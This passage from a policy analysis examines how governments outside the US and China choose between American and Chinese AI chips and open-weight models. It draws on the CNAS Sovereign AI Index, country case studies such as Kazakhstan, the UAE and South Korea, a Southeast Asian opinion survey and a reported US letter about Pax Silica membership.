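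The November rule on remote access doesn't resolve this. Its main restriction would not apply to an American host that downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs the model for a Kenyan bank, because the host is not renting chips to a Chinese company.

The sixteen providers could be handling only a small share of DeepSeek's traffic, with most customers using DeepSeek's own API. Some foreign demand does run on Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports Z.ai's statement that Chinese-made chips served every request during the Ox Alpha test. Foreign programmers were therefore using Chinese accelerators without importing any, and probably without knowing it.

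American technology may also have helped to build Chinese models. In July 2026 a White House official said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by using banned Nvidia chips and copying abilities from American models (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. If the official was right, even a Chinese model running on Huawei chips may owe some of its quality to American hardware.

### Why China exports few accelerators

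The best-documented attempts to sell Huawei's AI chips abroad are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Ascend accelerators by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia, according to Bloomberg. In July, it reported that Huawei was offering a few thousand older chips to buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a deal. Washington's agreement with Qatar alone covers a hundred times as many chips as the Malaysian plan.

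American pressure is part of the reason. In the same month as the Malaysian announcement, the US Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. A foreign data-centre company that also buys from Nvidia would have to take that risk seriously.

Supply is the larger obstacle. Feldgoise and colleagues write that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for foreign customers. The Institute for Progress notes that Chinese technology companies repeatedly name the chip shortage as their main bottleneck, and cites an estimate that the United States has five times as much AI supercomputing capacity as China. Chinese companies also have less money to invest than American ones. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest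 about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone.

Every accelerator Huawei ships abroad is one that Alibaba or DeepSeek can't use at home. Beijing might still approve a few sales for political reasons, and a few hundred chips would be enough for many ministries. Supplying a large foreign cloud company would take far more chips away from China's own developers.

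Selling tokens is an easier way to export Chinese computing power than selling the chips abroad. The chips stay in China, engineers can keep them busy with requests from several time zones, and Huawei doesn't need a repair service in every country. According to Z.ai, the Chinese chips it uses now match mainstream imported ones on cost per token for programming work. But it says their limited memory is the main technical problem, especially for requests with very long documents. If Chinese factories can supply enough memory, foreign customers could be paying to use Chinese chips through Chinese models long before China exports many of the chips.

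### Who gains influence from a mixed stack

Feldgoise and colleagues think the arrangement helps China. Wider use of its models adds to its soft power and supports Beijing's aim of becoming the leading supplier of AI to the Global South. It can also bring in money through licences like Kimi K3's, whose terms for large hosts apply above $20 million in annual sales. Lohn (2026) argued in testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that cheap Chinese models also reduce the leverage America would otherwise have as the world's technology supplier.

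Akimitsu draws the opposite conclusion from his analysis of the supply chain. He argues that whoever controls an input nobody else can supply has power over everything made with it. Popular models create demand for accelerators no matter who trained the models, and outside China that demand goes mostly to American chip designers. On this view, DeepSeek's popularity helps Nvidia sell chips.

Which government could interrupt the service depends on how a buyer uses the model.

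| How a foreign buyer uses a Chinese model | Who earns money | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's API, on Chinese chips | The developer and its suppliers | Beijing, at once |
| An American host, on American chips | The host and its chip suppliers, and the developer if the licence charges a fee | Washington, at once |
| The buyer's own machines, with American chips | Mainly the chipmaker, at purchase | Washington, slowly, by withholding new chips |

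Washington has real but limited power over American hosts. If it ordered them to drop Chinese models, the health ministry could take the same weights to a host in another country or install them on its own machines, which it couldn't do with a closed American model.

The second and third arrangements give Beijing much less power to coerce, because it can't recall the weights. It may still gain influence through developers' habits, but a government can't easily take those away to win a vote or a contract. America therefore loses more leverage than China gains, and much of the difference goes to buyers who can run the weights themselves.

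## How governments have chosen

Governments that want AI of their own have mostly run it on American chips, even when they chose a Chinese model. The fullest record of their choices is the Sovereign AI Index, a CNAS database of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. CNAS launched it in April 2026, and the second version, from August, lists 184 projects in 67 countries. Of the projects started in the first half of 2026, 80% were for infrastructure such as data centres.

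### What the Sovereign AI Index records

The methodology document, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), sets three conditions for including a project:

1. The government has signed or issued a formal document, such as a law, contract or grant, and contributes money or other resources.
2. The project has an explicit aim of strengthening domestic AI for the sake of national security, the economy, or the country's language and culture.
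3. The public contribution is at least $2 million for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. If the budget is secret, CNAS judges the scale from things like the hardware or the size of the model.

The CNAS index counts infrastructure only if it is in the country or its region. It leaves out "strategic partnerships" with no resources behind them and contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI through an API. The second exclusion affects the results a good deal. Kazakhstan has given teachers across the country access to OpenAI's models, but a purchase like that would not normally count, nor would a health ministry's chatbot that ran on a closed model. The index therefore shows what governments build and probably understates how much they rely on closed American models.

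Ten countries have nearly 40% of the sovereign AI projects counted in CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), or about seven each. The other 57 have about two each, and many have only one. India has the most, with 11.

Investment is even more concentrated, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan accounting for nearly two-thirds of what governments have disclosed, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. But CNAS warns that these totals mix early announcements with signed contracts and money already spent. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, for example, is listed with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. At $30,000 to $50,000 each, 4,000 accelerators would cost $120 million to $200 million, so the budget must cover much more than the chips.

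#### Chips and partners

Nvidia supplies accelerators for 45% of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of all infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those have an American one, so an American company takes part in at least half of all the projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% in April to 37% in August. The increase may reflect more independence or just less disclosure. The University of Cape Town, for instance, hasn't said whose accelerators it will use in a cluster it is building for African researchers. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that doesn't need American technology in the near term.

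#### Models

The index lists about 63 model projects. Of the 25 that disclose which existing model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama. Three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese models appear in six countries. Teams in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with help from the Chinese developer 01.AI.

Llama's lead is less secure than it looks. CNAS counts 21 models that developers trained from scratch, which leaves about 17 projects with an undisclosed base:

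> 63 − 25 − 21 = 17

That is more than the number known to use Llama, so fuller disclosure could change the ranking. The totals also go back to December 2022, and Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, so a team that chose its base model in 2023 or 2024 would hardly have considered one. Choices made since 2025 would be a better guide to current preferences. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios in *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that calls for sovereignty would probably lead much of the world, "at least on the margin", to prefer Chinese open-weight models.

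Training from scratch has become more common. The 21 projects are more than double the number at the end of 2024. They make up a third of the 63, though CNAS's August article puts the share at about 40%. About two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and all are far behind the frontier, but some are good at particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

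#### Motives

The index can't show why a government chose one supplier over another. CNAS includes only projects with a strategic aim, and it doesn't record which other offers the government received, what they cost or what loans came with them. CNAS writes that more countries are training their own models because they fear losing access to foreign ones. That is plausible, but a national model also serves local languages and gives researchers work. The data end in June 2026, too early to show how governments responded when Washington shut off Anthropic's newest models that month.

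### Five governments' choices

Individual cases say more about the alternatives and the reasons. None of these five governments has relied on one power for everything.

| Country | Chips | Models | Group joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Nvidia | Two based on Llama, one built with 01.AI | Pax Silica and WAICO |
| United Arab Emirates | Nvidia | At least one based on Qwen | Pax Silica |
| Singapore | Not part of this choice | Flagship based on Qwen | Pax Silica |
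| South Korea | Nvidia | Trained from scratch | Pax Silica |
| Uzbekistan | Wants American ones | Wants both American and Chinese ones | WAICO |

#### Kazakhstan

Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips. The country also plans a far larger site, the Data Center Valley in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz. Its AI minister says the site will hold 100,000 accelerators and cost $10 billion, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. Firebird, an American developer and Nvidia partner, signed framework agreements for the site in June 2026.

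A month later, during President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev's visit to Shanghai, Kazakh and Chinese companies signed more than 70 agreements with a stated value of over $15 billion. Some involved Huawei, and some involved the same Data Center Valley, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). American and Chinese companies could therefore work on the same site, perhaps with American accelerators and Chinese equipment or construction.

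Kazakhstan's language models also have mixed origins. KazLLM and Sherkala started from Meta's Llama, while AlemLLM is reportedly based on a proprietary model from the Chinese company 01.AI. That could leave the country more dependent on 01.AI than on Meta, whose model weights it already has.

Tokayev's stated reason is that no country should remain "only a consumer of artificial intelligence". The motive is also economic, since oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports and the government hopes AI will become an export industry. Neither reason explains why Kazakhstan went to 01.AI when it already had two models based on Llama. It may have wanted a second source, a better model or closer ties with Beijing.

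#### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates chose American companies for its largest computing project and accepted American conditions to get the chips. Its ambassador in Washington listed OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco among the partners in Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In February 2026 the Emirati company G42 proposed a system that would continuously verify where American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. G42 presumably volunteered for this inspection because it thought that getting more chips depended on it.

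The recorded reasons for the Abu Dhabi cloud are to keep sensitive government data in the emirate and to make the government "fully AI-native" by 2027. Both come from publicity by the suppliers, Oracle and Nvidia, so they may reflect marketing as much as Abu Dhabi's own aims.

The Emirates has been less exclusive in its choice of models. At least one of its government-backed projects uses Qwen, whose weights were free to download and could be used without an export licence.

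#### Singapore

Singapore's choice is the most informative about models, because the government-backed program AI Singapore had already adapted models from Google and Meta when it chose Alibaba's Qwen3. All three were free to download, so the price of the model can't have decided it. Language coverage is a likelier reason, since Qwen3 supports many languages and the program aims to serve those of the region. Quality or a more permissive licence may also have mattered.

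Although Singapore uses a Chinese base model, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains.

#### South Korea

South Korea could have adapted a foreign model, but its science ministry funded several consortia to train Korean ones from scratch. SK Telecom leads the consortium behind A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them for each token. The developers trained it in about 73 days, starting with 1,024 Nvidia H200s and ending with 1,536:

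> 1,024 × 73 × 24 ≈ 1.8 million accelerator-hours
> 1,536 × 73 × 24 ≈ 2.7 million accelerator-hours

That would cost between $3.6 million and $5.4 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. Many countries could afford the computing for such a model, but few have engineers like South Korea's.

The developers of A.X K1 aimed to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models" and to serve the Korean language and culture, according to their technical report. They published the weights under a licence that permits commercial use. A.X K1 would be unaffected if Anthropic or OpenAI stopped serving South Korea, but the next version will probably need more American accelerators. Rebellions, a Korean chip company in the consortium, may eventually reduce that dependence.

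#### Uzbekistan

Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, told a technology forum in Tashkent on 24 August that American companies offer "cutting-edge AI chips and AI models", while Chinese open-source models are "significantly cheaper". His government wants both, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026).

Khodjaev was describing a preference, and an official who hopes for good terms from both powers has reason to praise both. Still, the other four governments' choices fit his division of the market better than they fit either power's official hopes.

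### A survey about taking sides

Southeast Asians were almost evenly divided over whether their country should align with China or the United States if it had to choose. Turner reports in *Southeast Asia leans toward China over US, 2026 survey finds* that 52% chose China and 48% chose the United States. The figures come from a survey of 2,008 people in 11 countries, which the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore conducted between 5 January and 20 February 2026.

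A lead that small means little. Even a random sample of 2,008 people has a margin of error of about two points. The 52% also matches the simple average of the national results if Laos is counted as evenly split, so Brunei seems to count as much as Indonesia, which has about 600 times as many people. The leader has also changed each year, from China in 2024 to the United States in 2025 and back to China in 2026.

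The national results vary far more, but they are an unreliable guide to which AI group a government joined.

| Country | Chose China in the survey | Group joined |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | WAICO |
| Malaysia | 68% | WAICO |
| Singapore | 66% | Pax Silica |
| Brunei | 54% | WAICO |
| Laos | About 50% | WAICO |
| Vietnam | 41% | WAICO |
| Philippines | 23% | Pax Silica |

Singapore and Vietnam each joined the group led by the power that most of their survey respondents had not chosen. The share of Singaporean respondents choosing China over the United States rose from 47% to 66% in a year, and a few months later their government attended an American summit on AI supply chains. Asia Society attributes Singaporean opinion largely to trade with China, and the decision to join Pax Silica, the American-led group, to a wider strategy of hedging.

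The question is also a poor match for the decisions governments face. Respondents had to make a choice that most said they would rather avoid, and that choice covered trade, military ties and diplomacy together. Someone who would side with China in a crisis may still want Nvidia chips in the national data centre. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution, writing in Fulcrum's *US-China AI Competition*, expects Southeast Asian countries to seek benefits from both powers without committing to either's AI stack.

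A survey about AI would be more useful if the respondents were the people who sign contracts for ministries and companies. They could say which suppliers they considered, why they rejected the ones they didn't choose, and what discount would have changed their minds. The survey should have separate questions on chips, cloud services and models, because buyers most often get these from different suppliers, and a single answer for "AI" would hide that.

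### The American demand to choose

In August 2026 Washington seemed ready to force the choice that ISEAS had asked about. Reuters reported on 14 August that the State Department had drafted a letter warning its AI partners that taking part in Pax Silica might be incompatible with membership of rival groups. An American official told Reuters that Washington wanted to separate the two countries' technology ecosystems more clearly.

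The letter was meant for more countries than belong to Pax Silica. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, 35 governments signed a joint statement on AI opportunity, but only about 25 belong to Pax Silica. Bahrain, for example, signed without being a member. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports that critics have called the group unfocused, too centred on the United States and inconsistent in its membership, since Canada and Mexico are not in it. Bean still considers it the best-placed group of its kind.

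The joint statement contains no request that its signatories stay out of other groups, and it doesn't mention China. The text, in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports light regulation, cooperation on energy and minerals, and "trusted" AI models, both open and closed. The signatories would also explore exporting "our AI stack" together. Pax Silica's own declaration sets expectations about investment screening and the protection of sensitive technology, but it isn't binding, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The letter would therefore have added a condition after governments had signed.

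#### Whether Washington sent it

There is no public evidence that it did. On 10 September, The Times of Central Asia found no sign that Kazakhstan had received such a demand. On 9 November, Alekeyev (2026) stated in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* that the State Department had not sent the letter and might still reword it, but did not say how this was known.

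According to RUSI, Kazakhstan is the only country that belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister signed the American documents on 25 June, three weeks before the country became a founding member of WAICO. The letter could also affect governments that signed only the joint statement, if any of them belong to WAICO.

#### How governments responded

Nobody is known to have received the letter, and no government has formally answered it. Kazakh officials have not commented on it. On 18 August, four days after the Reuters report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research. Tokayev later told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that AI should not become "a new instrument of geopolitical confrontation and pressure". On 2 October a Kazakh telecom company signed an initial agreement with Firebird for a data centre.

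Eurasianet took the August events as a sign that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan would resist the American demand. That may be right, but academies usually prepare such agreements well before signing them, and The Times of Central Asia found no established connection between Tokayev's remarks and the draft. The events show only that neither country visibly retreated after a leaked threat that had no deadline or penalty.

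A letter with a deadline and a stated penalty would be a real test. Leaving WAICO might do Kazakhstan little direct harm, because the government's published summary of the agreement mentions no commitments on sharing data, access to computing or procurement. But losing American licences could ruin its plans for Ekibastuz. Under the coercion model of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, Kazakhstan would then give in, unless it expected Beijing to punish it by withdrawing some of the $15 billion in deals.

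Kazakhstan also has uranium to bargain with. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said in January that minerals and semiconductor manufacturing raise "different levels of sensitivity". Washington could therefore keep buying Kazakhstan's minerals while refusing to license chips for a site where Chinese companies work.

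American advisers disagree about how hard Washington should push other countries to adopt American AI. Axios reported in June that Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". CNAS considers it neither realistic nor wise to expect other countries to adopt the whole American stack, and advises Washington to make access more predictable instead. Hass warns that heavy pressure could drive Southeast Asian countries to accept China's offers.

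### Which reasons fit the choices

Almost all of this evidence describes what governments chose, and very little shows why. The index lists projects, the memberships show who signed, and officials gave their explanations with an audience in mind. The clearest causal evidence is narrow. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer was late because the country had to wait for an American licence, but it still bought the American chips. None of the five governments has published the rival bids it turned down, so their reasons have to be inferred from which explanations fit the most cases.

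The need for permission to buy chips would explain why the Emirates accepted inspections and why Kazakhstan joined an American initiative while planning a huge data centre. But scarcity would explain these choices almost as well, because Huawei could not have supplied 100,000 accelerators anyway. Joining Pax Silica also does not guarantee easier access. Singapore is a member, but in November the US Commerce Department still included it among the five countries facing a new licence requirement.

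Price only partly explains which models governments choose. It may well lead a government to prefer an open-weight model to a closed one, as Khodjaev's remarks suggest, but it can't explain a choice between Qwen and Llama, which are both free to download. The governments with Qwen-based projects also include both Uganda's and those of Singapore and the Emirates, which could easily have paid for something else.

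Kazakhstan, Singapore and South Korea each chose to adapt or train a model because they wanted AI that worked better in languages foreign developers tend to neglect. They took three different routes, so this shared goal can't by itself explain which supplier a country picks.

Security ties best predicted how countries treated Huawei's 5G equipment. The pattern looks similar for chips but doesn't extend to models. Singapore and the Emirates belong to the American-led Pax Silica and have used Qwen, a Chinese model, while South Korea, which hosts a large American military force, funded its own model. A government can use a Chinese base model without giving a Chinese company any role in its networks, which may be why Washington's partners have felt free to use one.

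Finance is the hardest of governments' reasons to assess. The Emirates can pay for its own projects. Kazakhstan probably needs outside money for Ekibastuz, where both American and Chinese companies have signed agreements, but the announcements give headline values and no loan terms. If a Chinese bank turned out to be lending at 3%, as state banks did to Huawei's customers, finance would look much more important.

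The wish for local control is strongest where governments train models from scratch, as in South Korea and Switzerland. It also helps explain why so many others adapt open-weight models, which they can keep. A simpler, competing explanation is that subsidising national technology is popular with voters and local companies. A government moved mainly by fear of being cut off would fund backup systems and spare chips as well as a national model.

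Researchers could use the new American licence requirement to measure at least one of these causes. They could compare what governments and data-centre companies in the five countries buy before and after 19 November 2026 with purchases in similar countries whose rules didn't change. If orders for Huawei chips or contracts with Chinese clouds rose only in the five, permission to buy would be a likely cause. If orders moved to American-run data centres instead, the rule would have changed who owns the machines but not who supplies their chips.
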